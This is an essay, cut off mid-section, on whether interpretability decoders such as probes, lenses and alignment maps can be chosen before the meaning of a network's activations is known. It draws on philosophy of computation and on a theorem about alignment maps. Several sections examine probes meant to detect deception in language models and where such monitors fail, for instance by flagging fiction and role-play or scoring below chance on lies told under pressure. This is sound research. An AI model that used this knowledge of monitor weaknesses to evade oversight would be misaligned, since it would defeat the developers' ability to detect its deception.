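# Can the method for reading a neural network's representations be fixed before their meaning is known?

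## How a network's internal states are read, and what it would mean to fix the method first

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers from the list before it. The list that one layer computes for one input is called an *activation*, or state. Training shapes these numbers only indirectly, by adjusting the weights that connect the layers, and nobody assigns them meanings during training. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of such networks, try to supply the meanings afterwards. For instance, they may want to know whether a language model's state differs between its honest answers and its lies.

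To read a network's internal states, a researcher needs a rule that takes an activation and returns a meaning. A *decoding scheme*, or decoder, is any such rule together with the choices that produced it. Can she choose the decoder before she knows what the states mean? If she picks it because it returns the meaning she hoped for, that meaning may come from the decoder and not from the network.

### Directions, probes and features

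An activation made of *d* numbers is a point in a space with *d* dimensions. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026), a study of academic prose that a language model wrote in different national personas, represented each text as one point in a space of 2,560 dimensions. A *direction* is a line in such a space, and an activation's position along it measures some property. The position is the sum of the products of each number in the activation and the matching number in the direction. For the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The idea that a network's concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

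Many directions come from a *probe*, a small model that a researcher trains on labelled activations to predict a property of the input. A linear probe computes

ŷ = g(W·h + b),

where h is the activation, W and b are numbers that training adjusts, and g turns the result into a prediction, such as a probability. If the probe predicts the property well on new inputs, the property is decodable from that layer. That is a modest finding. As Barez and colleagues point out, an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer ever uses.

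Researchers use the word *feature* for two different things, which causes confusion. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known interpretability papers. In one, features "are connected by weights", which puts them inside the network. In another, they are things like the colour red or a dog snout, which belong to the picture. Philosophers call the physical or numerical state that does the representing the *vehicle*, and what it represents the *content*. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend the same distinction for neural networks, because it separates the question of which contents a model represents from the question of which neurons or directions carry them.

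Finding the internal state that carries a representation does not establish what that state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) gives the example of a brain state that occurs whenever its owner sees a dog. The dog causes the state, but so do the pattern of light it reflects and the image on the retina, and it is unclear why the state should represent one of these causes rather than another.

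### One string, two decoders

*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) describes a string of bits that one program decodes as a JPEG image and another as an MP3 recording. Lässig concludes from this example that nothing inherent in the string determines its content.

An activation is also a string of numbers, and nothing in the network specifies which program correctly decodes it. A researcher has to supply the decoder, usually a probe she has trained herself. If the probe performs well, the reason may be structure in the activations or the probe's own capacity to fit the target. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls this uncertainty the attribution problem.

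This matters outside philosophy because developers would like to monitor language models for deception by reading their activations, in case the models' text shows no sign of it. Such a monitor relies on a decoder, and an alarm means "the model intends to deceive" only if the decoder identifies that intention correctly. Williams and colleagues list detecting deception from internal states among the field's open problems, and add that it is unsettled whether current models have the mental states that lying requires.

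### The choices behind one probe

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a deception probe of this sort on Gemma 2 9B, an openly available language model. Their procedure is a good example because they documented each step.

The researchers fed the model about 200 short statements of fact, some true and some false, as if the model had written them. Before each statement, an instruction told the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. This instruction determined the label, and the probe had to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. A language model computes a separate activation at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the researchers also had to choose which activations to use. They chose layer 20 and averaged over all tokens of the statement except the last five. They left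 those out because an unfinished statement, such as "The blue whale is the...", is not yet true or false, so the probe should have to rely on the model's intent and not on the truth of the statement.

The function was a linear boundary. The training objective was logistic regression, which rewards confident correct predictions, plus a penalty on large weights. The paper sets no threshold for an alarm because it measures performance by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random deceptive reply above a random honest one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Anyone who uses the probe in practice will need a threshold. The last element is the name for what the probe detects, which the paper gives as deceptive *intent*.

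| Choice | In the deception probe | Does it depend on the meaning sought? |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Short statements of fact | Partly: they must suit the contrast |
| Labels | Honest or deceptive instruction | Yes |
| Layer and token position | Layer 20, last five tokens left out | Yes, if picked by score or to isolate the meaning |
| Type of function | Linear | No, if settled beforehand |
| Training objective | Logistic regression with a penalty | The formula no; the strength of the penalty yes, if tuned by score |
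| Threshold | None in the study | Yes, if set on examples of the property |
| Name | "Deceptive intent" | Yes |

The pair of instructions, which defines the labels, matters far more to a probe's performance than the other choices. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of these choices and measured how much of the variation in performance each choice explained. The instructions explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the selection of tokens 0.6%. On a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

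The small share for the layer comes from Gemma probes that covered only layers 20, 25 and 31. Over a wider range, the layer can matter a good deal. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports more than 54,000 probing evaluations on language models, in which the choice of layer and the choice of component within the layer both changed the results. The study also tried a rule of always reading the same component at 60% of the network's depth, whatever the task. *Nationality encoding* instead used labelled examples to choose the layer, comparing layers by cross-validation on 216 training texts before testing the best one once on 54 held-back texts. Testing on held-back texts guards against a lucky score, but the choice of layer still depends on nationality.

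The presumed meaning of a representation can also influence the method through the training objective, where the influence is harder to notice. Penalties on large weights affect which direction a linear probe finds, and some researchers choose the strength of the penalty by how well the property can then be decoded. For probes that predict a quantity, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) instead proposes choosing the strength at which interventions along the direction come closest to having the effects expected if the network uses that direction.

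The property that the training labels mark may also differ from the one the probe is named for. The standard probe in the deception study flagged many harmless passages of fiction. It also marked as deceptive a truthful answer about the 737 MAX that the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson. Probes trained on the short statements of fact performed unevenly. The standard one reached an AUC of 0.984 on a set of straightforward lies that the model had been told to tell, but only 0.374, worse than chance, on a set of lies told under pressure. Another such probe, with labels built around dishonesty under pressure, reached 0.697 on that second set. When the researchers took training labels from the same dataset they tested on, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations evidently supported near-perfect separation in almost every case.

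### Four activations and sixteen labellings

The type of function is the only choice in the table that a researcher can make without considering the meaning, and a small calculation shows what depends on it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and only ever produces four activations, the corners of a square at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Any yes/no property of the inputs assigns a yes or a no to each corner, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible assignments.

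If the decoder is a lookup table that lists the answer for each corner, it can reproduce all 16 labellings. Its success with any one of them is therefore certain before anyone looks at the network.

Now let the decoder be a straight line with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. It can reproduce 14 of the 16 labellings: the two that give all corners the same label, the eight that label one corner differently from the rest, and the four that separate one side of the square from the opposite side. The other two give diagonal corners the same label, for example "yes" to (0,0) and (1,1) and "no" to the others. No line can reproduce these. Suppose the decoder answers "yes" where w₁x + w₂y + b is positive and "no" where it is negative. In the example, the two yes-corners require b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two no-corners require w₁ + b < 0 and w₂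 + b < 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, which contradicts the first sum.

With more neurons, a flat boundary can reproduce a smaller share of the possible labellings, provided that all the corners occur. Three neurons give a cube whose corners can be labelled in 256 ways, and a flat boundary can reproduce 104 of them. With four neurons, it can reproduce 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3%.

Real probes often work under the opposite conditions, with few points in many dimensions. In the nationality study, the 216 training texts lay in 2,560 dimensions. Unless such points line up in some special way, a flat boundary can separate them under *every* possible labelling, just as the lookup table could with the square. The evidence therefore has to come from the texts held back, because a good fit to the training texts is not evidence in this case.

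More flexible probes raise the same worry sooner. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) trained 720 probes on models that do addition. A stronger probe showed a pattern that the linear probe did not, which the paper attributes to the stronger probe partly solving the sums itself.

### Three ways for a decoder to be independent

"Fixing the method first" can mean several things, and a decoder may satisfy one of them and fail the rest.

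A decoder is *fixed in form* when the researcher chooses the kind of rule, such as "linear only", before naming the meaning to look for. The deception probe can meet this condition, but it still needs labels to find its direction, and the researcher still has to decide to allow only linear rules. *Use and usability* (2026) gives two common reasons for that decision: simple decoders need less data, and they may approximate what the next layer or brain area can extract. The same paper warns that single neurons can perform non-linear computations, so a linear decoder may extract less than the next layer or brain area can.

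A decoder is *fixed without labels* when its parameters are set without using examples labelled with the meaning sought. The best-known case is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions by reconstructing activations from a few of them at a time. Even without labels, the decoder's form may still depend on the meaning sought, because a researcher could run several label-free methods, some linear and some not, and keep the one whose output looks most like honesty.

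A decoder is *fixed by the system* when facts about the network, rather than the interpreter's choice, make it the right one. This condition concerns what makes a decoder correct, while the other two concern how someone found it. Suppose the way later layers use a state makes one complicated, non-linear decoder the right one, but a researcher finds it only after trying many kinds of probe on labelled examples. Her decoder would be fixed by the system, but not in either of the other two senses. It is disputed whether the facts about any network determine a right decoder.

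A method can have a set form and use no labels, yet still lack the third kind of independence. The *logit lens* is an example. Every language model ends with a matrix that turns its last activation into a score for each possible next token, and the logit lens applies that matrix to activations from earlier layers. The method is linear, and all its numbers come from the network. But the interpreter chooses to apply the matrix at, say, layer 6, and Barez and colleagues note that the activations there may have a different format from the one the matrix requires.

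Two rival lenses also use no labels for the meaning. The *tuned lens* first applies a linear correction plus a constant to the activation, which researchers train to make the lens's predictions match the network's final output. The *Jacobian lens* measures how a small change in the earlier activation would alter the last one, averages this over many prompts, and uses the average as its correction. The three lenses can return different tokens for the same activation. Barez and colleagues report that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps of a computation more than the logit lens does. Since all three come from the network without labels, a researcher needs some other reason to prefer one.

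### Swapping parts of a state

In decoding, researchers only observe activations. They can also change an activation and watch what the network does next. In the standard experiment of this type, the *interchange intervention*, they replace part of the activation for one input with the same part of the activation for another input, then let the network continue running.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) includes experiments on a task whose input is two pairs of items. The correct answer is "yes" if the items within each pair are equal, or if they are unequal in both pairs. One hypothesis is that a network solves the task with an algorithm that computes two intermediate variables, *left* (1 if the items in the first pair are equal, otherwise 0) and *right* (the same for the second pair), and then compares them.

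For the input A A B C, *left* is 1 and *right* is 0, so the answer is "no". For D E F F, *left* is 0 and *right* is 1, so the answer is again "no". If we run the algorithm on A A B C but give *left* its value from D E F F, both variables are 0 and the answer becomes "yes". If the network works the same way, the corresponding swap inside it should also produce a "yes".

The difficulty is finding the corresponding part. Suppose a layer's two neurons hold the sum and the difference of the variables, (*left* + *right*, *left* − *right*), and the rest of the network answers "yes" exactly when the second number is 0. The first input gives (1, 1) and the second gives (1, −1). Swapping the first neuron replaces a 1 with a 1, so the network still answers "no".

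An *alignment map* avoids this problem. It is an invertible function that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, so that parts of it can match the algorithm's variables. Here, half the sum of the two numbers gives *left* and half their difference gives *right*, which turns the activations into (1, 0) and (0, 1). Replacing the first coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (0, 0). This is still (0, 0) when converted back into neuron values, and the network answers "yes", as predicted from the algorithm.

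*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, as the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm behave alike. The two variables have four combinations of values, so there are 16 ways to pair a combination that receives the swap with one that supplies it. With the alignment map, the imaginary network agrees with the algorithm in all 16, an IIA of 100%. Changing only the map, so that a single raw neuron is swapped, reduces agreement to 8, an IIA of 50%, whichever neuron is used.

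In practice nobody knows the right map in advance, so researchers train it. In the usual procedure, as Sutter and colleagues describe it, they adjust the map until the network's outputs after the swaps match those the hypothesised algorithm predicts. The algorithm serves the same purpose as a probe's labels, so this procedure does not fix the map without labels, though researchers can fix the map's form without them. Sutter and colleagues compare maps that leave the neurons as they are, maps that rotate or mirror the space, and non-linear maps whose flexibility the experimenter can increase.

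## The view that any state can be given any meaning

The most sceptical answer to whether the decoder can be fixed first is that there is no right decoder. According to this view, anyone free to choose the decoder can make any state mean anything, so the meaning always comes from that choice. Philosophers developed this argument for physical objects in general in the 1980s and 1990s, and Sutter and colleagues proved a version of it for neural networks in 2025.

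### Putnam's stone

The philosophical argument concerns *implementation*, the relation between an abstract program and a physical thing that runs it. On the simplest account, an object runs a program if someone can match its physical states to the program's states so that the physical states follow one another as the program requires. Hilary Putnam, in *Representation and Reality* (1988), argued that by this standard every ordinary object runs every finite automaton that takes no input. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next.

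A simplified traffic light has three states and changes from red to green, green to amber, and amber back to red. The following argument shows that a stone lying in the sun runs this automaton for six minutes.

1. Divide the time into six intervals of one minute. Let s₁ stand for all the exact physical states that the stone passes through in the first minute, s₂ for those of the second minute, and so on up to s₆.
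2. Check that no exact state occurs in two intervals. Putnam argues that none does, because light and gravity from the stone's changing surroundings keep altering it slightly.
3. Write down what the automaton does in six steps: red, green, amber, red, green, amber.
4. Define "red" as "s₁ or s₄", "green" as "s₂ or s₅" and "amber" as "s₃ or s₆".

Under these definitions, the stone goes from red to green, from green to amber and from amber to red every time. Under different definitions, the same six states also fit an automaton that counts to 2 and then stops.

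| Minute | Physical state | As a traffic light | As a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₁ | red | 0 |
| 2 | s₂ | green | 1 |
| 3 | s₃ | amber | 2 |
| 4 | s₄ | red | 2 |
| 5 | s₅ | green | 2 |
| 6 | s₆ | amber | 2 |

The second step matters because a physical state that recurred in a later minute might need two different labels. Apart from that, the argument uses almost no facts about the stone. Curtis-Trudel points out in *Computation in Context* that the argument depends on how many states the object has, not on what those states are like, how they are arranged or how they interact.

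If the argument is right, it undermines computational explanations. Curtis-Trudel gives the example of a laptop whose sorting time grows with the square of the length of the list. We would normally explain this by saying that the laptop uses selection sort, and that the time would grow more slowly with a faster method such as mergesort. But if the laptop runs every program at once, it also runs mergesort, and the explanation fails.

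### Searle's wall

John Searle made a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He wrote that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. Schweizer notes in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* (2019) that Searle asserted this without proof, and that Jack Copeland supplied one in 1996.

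Searle's main claim was that computation is relative to an observer. A voltage counts as a 0 or a 1 only because someone treats it that way, whereas an object's mass does not depend on an observer. Searle did not base this claim on the wall, and he allowed that a stricter definition of computation might exclude it.

A simple circuit shows what he meant. Suppose it outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, the circuit computes AND: the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we swap the labels, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same circuit computes OR. Curtis-Trudel uses this example and adds that some early electronic computers used the swapped labels.

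### Chalmers's reply

David Chalmers answered Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). His first point is that a program specifies what would happen in each of its states, including those that a particular run never reaches. If a cloud had covered the sun in the second minute, a real traffic light would still have changed from green to amber. The stone, however, would have entered a physical state that is not in the table, and the labelling does not specify what should follow.

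Chalmers showed that this requirement is too weak by itself. An object might have one part that works as a reliable clock and another, a dial, that can be set at the start and then stays fixed. Each combination of dial setting and clock reading is a distinct state, and the object would move on to the next reading whatever else happened. We can therefore label the combinations to match any automaton that takes no input, and the labels would remain correct even in situations that never arise.

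Chalmers's second point is that the states of interesting programs have parts. A computer's memory, for example, holds many separate values, and the next value of each depends on several others. He therefore requires each component of the program's state to correspond to its own part of the physical object, and the parts to influence one another as the program specifies. A program with 20 yes/no components has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations of values, and the object's parts would have to follow the program's rules starting from any of them. The parts of a stone are extremely unlikely to do this for a program chosen in advance.

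I think Chalmers's reply succeeds against the stone and the wall. It doesn't settle whether Searle's circuit computes AND or OR, because the circuit meets both requirements under either reading. Chalmers also accepts that one object can run several programs, and denies only that it runs every program. So an observer still has some freedom in choosing labels, though much less than Putnam claimed.

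### The theorem for neural networks

The interchange interventions described earlier appear to include both of Chalmers's requirements. A swap puts the network into a state it might never reach on its own, and each variable of the algorithm has its own coordinates. Geiger, Harding and Icard base a general account of implementation on this sort of matching. One might therefore expect high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to be hard to get unless the network works like the algorithm.

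Chalmers required separate physical parts, whereas the coordinates in an interchange intervention come from the alignment map, which may mix all the neurons of a layer. Researchers have a good reason to allow some mixing, since networks often spread information over many neurons, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how much.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the maps used, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five assumptions. Each layer has an invertible map under which every interchange intervention produces the output that the algorithm predicts, so the IIA is 100%. The theorem covers the interventions that researchers normally use, in which the replacement values come from running the network on some input, possibly with earlier swaps.

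The assumptions are as follows.

- **The inputs are countable.** This means that one could in principle put them in a numbered list, even an endless one. It holds for texts, and for digital images of a given size.
- **Different inputs give different activations at every layer.** The network never loses the distinction between two inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have this property with probability 1 when their weights are random, if one ignores the rounding of numbers in a computer.
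- **Every output is reachable from every layer.** For each possible answer, some activation at that layer would make the rest of the network give that answer, with no tie for first place. Some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens, but the paper cites evidence that this is rare in practice.
- **The network is big enough.** It needs a separate neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in layers that respect the order in which the algorithm computes them, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
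- **The network solves the task.** Its answer is correct for every input when nobody intervenes.

These conditions are fairly mild. The second fails only if two inputs collide, which would require a randomly drawn weight to take one exact value, and the probability of that is zero.

### How the proof works

The proof relies on a continuous space having far more points than there are inputs. In the earlier task, the answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. Suppose the map gives each activation three new coordinates, one for *left*, one for *right* and a spare. It sends the activation for A A B C to (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the activation for D E F F to (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and so on, with a different number for every input.

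Each coordinate now identifies the whole input. For example, the *left* coordinate of the first activation is 0.1, and anyone with the list of inputs can look up that 0.1 means A A B C, for which *left* is 1. The coordinate therefore determines the value of *left*, but also everything else about the input.

Suppose we replace the *left* coordinate of the first activation with that of the second, which gives (0.2, 0.1, 0.1). No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can still assign it to any activation. We can tell from the numbers that *left* came from D E F F, where it is 0, and *right* from A A B C, where it is also 0. The algorithm's answer for these values is "yes", so the map assigns the combination to an activation from which the rest of the network outputs "yes".

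Such an activation exists because of the third assumption. There are uncountably many, since a network's output changes smoothly and all activations close enough to the first one give the same answer. Only countably many combinations must be assigned an activation, so an unused one is always available and the map can remain invertible. Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer, and the spare coordinate preserves the information that later layers need.

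In this construction, the network itself doesn't have to separate *left* from *right*, because the map does so, much as a lookup table reproduced all 16 labellings of the square. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as extreme overfitting, because it requires complete knowledge of the network and the algorithm.

### What trained maps can do

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps and measured their IIA on interventions they had not used for training.

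Their first network had three layers of 16 neurons and solved the task with the two pairs of items, where each item was a list of four numbers. Without interventions, its accuracy was above 99%. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this task because the set of possible lists of real numbers is uncountable, although a computer can represent only finitely many of them. The linear maps were the rotations and reflections described earlier, and the non-linear map was a ten-layer invertible network. Each map was trained on 1,280,000 interventions.

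With the linear maps, the IIA for the variables *left* and *right* fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher who used only linear maps would probably conclude that the network computes the two variables early and then merges them into an answer. With the non-linear map, the IIA was close to its maximum in all three layers, so that conclusion no longer follows.

They then applied maps to an untrained network of the same kind, with random weights. With the most flexible map, the best of five runs reached an IIA above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

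The second task, indirect object identification, uses real language models. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the model has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. If the pattern is ABAB, as in "A and B... A gave it to", the answer is B, and otherwise it is A.

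Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on the openly available Pythia language models, using sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map at the middle layer, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size perfectly. It also matched the two smaller models after training, though less well. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the smaller models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which would make the necessary information harder to extract with the map.

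For the largest model, they followed how the result changed during training. The model began to get the task right around training step 3,000.

| Alignment map | Result on the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Near-perfect at every step, including before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
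| Linear | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

The network therefore needed less and less help from the map as it learned the task.

### Networks that cannot do the task

The untrained models and the two small ones do not solve the task, so they violate the fifth assumption and the theorem does not cover them. Their high scores are a purely experimental finding.

The proof needs an assumption that the experiments don't, because the theorem also covers runs without a swap. In those runs, the map transforms the activation, its inverse undoes the change, and the network gives its usual answer. If that answer is wrong, no map can correct it. But IIA only counts runs with a swap, where the map can send the mixed coordinates to an activation that yields the desired answer. A model that cannot pick the right name by itself can therefore still score 100%.

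I think these results are worse for the method than the theorem is, because in the experiments the method gets a perfect score for an ability the network does not have. The theorem concerns networks that perform the task, and shows that we cannot tell which algorithm they use.

Testing on held-out data does not solve the problem, because the trained maps passed that test. Sutter and colleagues measured the scores above on new interventions. The test would rule out the map in the proof, which is a lookup table and so is useless for inputs missing from the table. It was also informative in the nationality study, where a probe could have fitted its training texts under any labelling.

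Held-out data only rule out that the map has memorised its examples. A good score could still mean either that the network computes the variable or that the map has learned a general rule for computing it from what the activation retains of the input. Such a rule is simple for the sentences about Juana and Kristi, since it only has to check which of the first two names is repeated. If the network is untrained, a good score presumably comes from a rule the map has learned.

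The maps failed a harder test, with low IIA when the training and test sentences had no names in common. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be central to this kind of research. I agree that the stricter test is better, but a map trained on many more names might pass it, and we would then face the same two explanations again.

### As much information as the text

A related argument applies to probes. Tiago Pimentel, who also worked on the theorem, presented it with colleagues in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They proposed treating probing as a way to estimate *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

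Let X be the input text, f(X) the activation that the network computes from it, and Z some property, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural. Computing something from a text cannot add information about the property, so

I(Z; f(X)) ≤ I(Z; X).

If different texts always give different activations, then we can also recover the text from the activation. The text is in that case something computed from the activation, and the same principle gives

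I(Z; X) ≤ I(Z; f(X)).

Together, the two inequalities imply that the activation and the text contain the same amount of information about the property. If half of the sentences have a plural subject and the text always determines which ones, the text contains 1 bit of information about whether the subject is plural. The activation at layer 1, the activation at layer 20, and the activation of a network with random weights each contain 1 bit as well.

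"How much information does this layer contain about grammar?" is therefore a poor question to ask about a network, because the answer is the same for every layer that loses no information. Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that researchers who want to estimate information should use the probe that performs best, however complex it is, because a weaker probe underestimates the amount. This went against the common practice of choosing simple probes so that the probe does not learn the task itself.

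This is discouraging for anyone who wants to monitor a model for deception. If a network's computations involve no randomness, its later states follow from the text it has received so far. A sufficiently powerful decoder could therefore predict what the network is about to do from that text alone, so accurate warnings of deception would not show that the decoder had found anything in the network's internal states.

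The argument requires that the activation lose no information, which is the theorem's second assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds for all the activations of a layer taken together. They only conjecture it for the activation at the last token alone, which many probes read.

### What the theorem leaves open

If every algorithm for a task can reach an IIA of 100%, an IIA of 100% gives us no reason to prefer one of them. I think this part of the sceptic's argument is sound. But to conclude that no decoder is better than any other, the sceptic also needs to claim that every way of restricting decoders is arbitrary, and the theorem does not address that claim. Its proof relies on maps that can send each activation anywhere, and the proof fails if the maps must be linear.

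The experiments give some reason to doubt the claim. The tests on the largest Pythia model used the same type of map throughout training, while the network changed. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's ability, so the rise must reflect something about the network. The choice of linear maps cannot explain the difference between early and late training, although someone could still object to that choice.

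Another result supports the same conclusion. Sutter and colleagues also tested a third algorithm for the task with the two pairs, which stores a copy of the first item and computes the answer directly from it. The theorem suggests that a map should exist for this algorithm too, but even the trained non-linear maps stayed at an IIA of around 50%. The non-linear map reached over 99% on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when it was trained on the full set, so it apparently lacked the capacity to fit so many.

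Measurements of the activations suggest why. In the third layer, the closest pairs of activations that agreed on both *left* and *right* were about 45 times closer together than the closest pairs that did not. For the raw inputs, the ratio was only about 2. Training had apparently pushed together inputs that the task allows the network to treat alike, which makes it hard for a map to recover the exact first item. So even with flexible maps, some algorithms were much easier to fit to the network than others.

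This does not establish which restriction is correct. Linear and non-linear maps gave different results about where the small network computes its variables, and we still have to choose which to believe. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss information that the network stores in another form, but once we allow non-linear maps, we have no principled way to decide how complex they may be. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read the Pythia results as support for linear representations, but admit that they cannot justify this formally. The IIA of a linear map also sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may partly learn the task.

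### Fifty-two cards or one pack

Some philosophers accept that every object runs every program but deny that this makes computation trivial. Curtis-Trudel defends this position with an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. If I hand you a pile of playing cards and ask for "the number", you cannot answer until you know what to count. The pile contains 52 cards but only one pack. Counting is still meaningful, because the answer to "How many cards?" is a matter of fact.

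Curtis-Trudel suggests that computation works in the same way. A *labelling scheme* sorts an object's physical states into types and assigns a value to each type. An object runs a program only relative to such a scheme, but once we have chosen a scheme, we can examine the object to find out whether it runs the program. If 5 volts means 1, for example, we can measure a circuit to find out whether it computes AND, and it may well not.

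On this account, even the stone has non-trivial computational properties relative to Putnam's labels, but they are not useful for understanding stones. Curtis-Trudel holds that the labels even allow predictions, such as that the stone will be in state A next if it is in state B now. That seems too generous to me, because to write down the labels beforehand, someone would already have to know which physical states the stone would pass through. The labels therefore add nothing to the prediction.

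Curtis-Trudel doubts that there is a general answer to what makes one scheme better than another, but thinks that particular projects provide good reasons for choosing one. Engineers build circuits with two stable voltage ranges, so it makes sense to sort the states by those ranges. A scheme for studying a brain should fit the observed behaviour and what is known about the brain's structure. Schweizer takes a similar position but puts more weight on behaviour. If we describe a vending machine as an automaton, the inputs have to be real coins and the outputs real cans, and the steps in between have to follow the machine's actual mechanism. A bucket of water may match the structure of a program for language, but it produces no sentences, so there is no behaviour for the program to explain.

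The requirement to fit behaviour would exclude some of the maps discussed above. The algorithm for indirect objects always picks the right name and an untrained Pythia model does not, so the algorithm fails as a description of that model, whatever its IIA. But the requirement does not help with a network that does solve the task, because the fifth assumption requires all the algorithms covered by the theorem to match such a network's behaviour. To choose between them, we would have to look at the network's internal structure, and that brings back the question of which maps to allow.

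Comparing readings of a network to ways of counting cards has another problem. The same pile can be both fifty-two cards and one pack, but readings of a network can conflict. When the deception probe described earlier flagged a model that was truthfully playing a company spokesperson, one could read the state as an intention to deceive or as the playing of a role, and a developer would respond differently to each. Knowing that each reading is non-trivial relative to some scheme would not help her choose between them. Curtis-Trudel's best suggestion for such cases is to prefer the scheme whose predictions hold up in a wider range of new situations. If one reading did better by that standard, the developer would have a reason to prefer it that did not depend on which meaning she had hoped to find.

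## The view that limiting the decoder's form is enough

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues depends on maps that can send each activation anywhere, so an obvious response is to forbid such maps. On this view, a researcher should choose which type of decoder to allow, usually a linear one, before she looks for any particular meaning. If a decoder this simple can detect honesty or plural subjects from the activations, she should attribute the result mostly to the network, because the decoder could hardly have computed it by itself.

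Limiting the decoder's form is enough only if there is a reason beyond convenience to choose linear decoders and a way to tell how much a decoder computes by itself.

### Why linear decoders

The usual reason is the linear representation hypothesis, which Sutter and colleagues define as the claim that networks encode information in linear subspaces of activation space. A line or plane through the origin is a linear subspace. Under a stricter hypothesis, individual neurons have a special status, and under a looser one, any non-linear arrangement is allowed.

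The main argument for the linear hypothesis comes from how networks are built. A simple layer computes

g(W·h + b),

which is also the formula for a linear probe. Each row of W is a direction. Each neuron in the next layer measures the position of h along its own row, adds a constant and applies g, which is often a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. In a transformer, a rescaling step usually comes first, but the main components of each layer then also begin by multiplying the activation by matrices. If a property lies along a direction, a single neuron in the next layer can therefore pick it up in one step. So the preference for linear decoders is more than the interpreter's taste, because the network itself starts with linear readings.

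The argument is strongest at the output. In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues quote Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio's view that a deep classifier's task is to produce a final representation that a linear classifier can easily use. Language models also end with a matrix, so training pushes the last activation towards making the next token linearly readable. But this reasoning covers only the last layer and the next token. Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez objected in 2019 that training doesn't explicitly aim to make information linearly separable in most representations, so there is little reason to expect it to be.

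Another weakness is that a layer applies a nonlinear function after its linear step. In the earlier example of the square, the answer is "yes" at (0,0) and (1,1) and "no" at the other two corners, and no straight line can separate the two groups. If one neuron computes x − y, another computes y − x, and both replace negative results with 0, their sum is 0 at both yes-corners and 1 at both no-corners. The property now lies along a direction, which it didn't in the layer before. A linear probe on that earlier layer would miss a property that the network can extract with only two neurons.

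### Random labels as a comparison

By 2019, researchers had used probes to find a great deal of grammar in language models. Some probes were linear and others had several layers, and researchers agreed little on how to design them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb.

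For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might be a verb every time. Knowledge of grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The measure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, in per cent:

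| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

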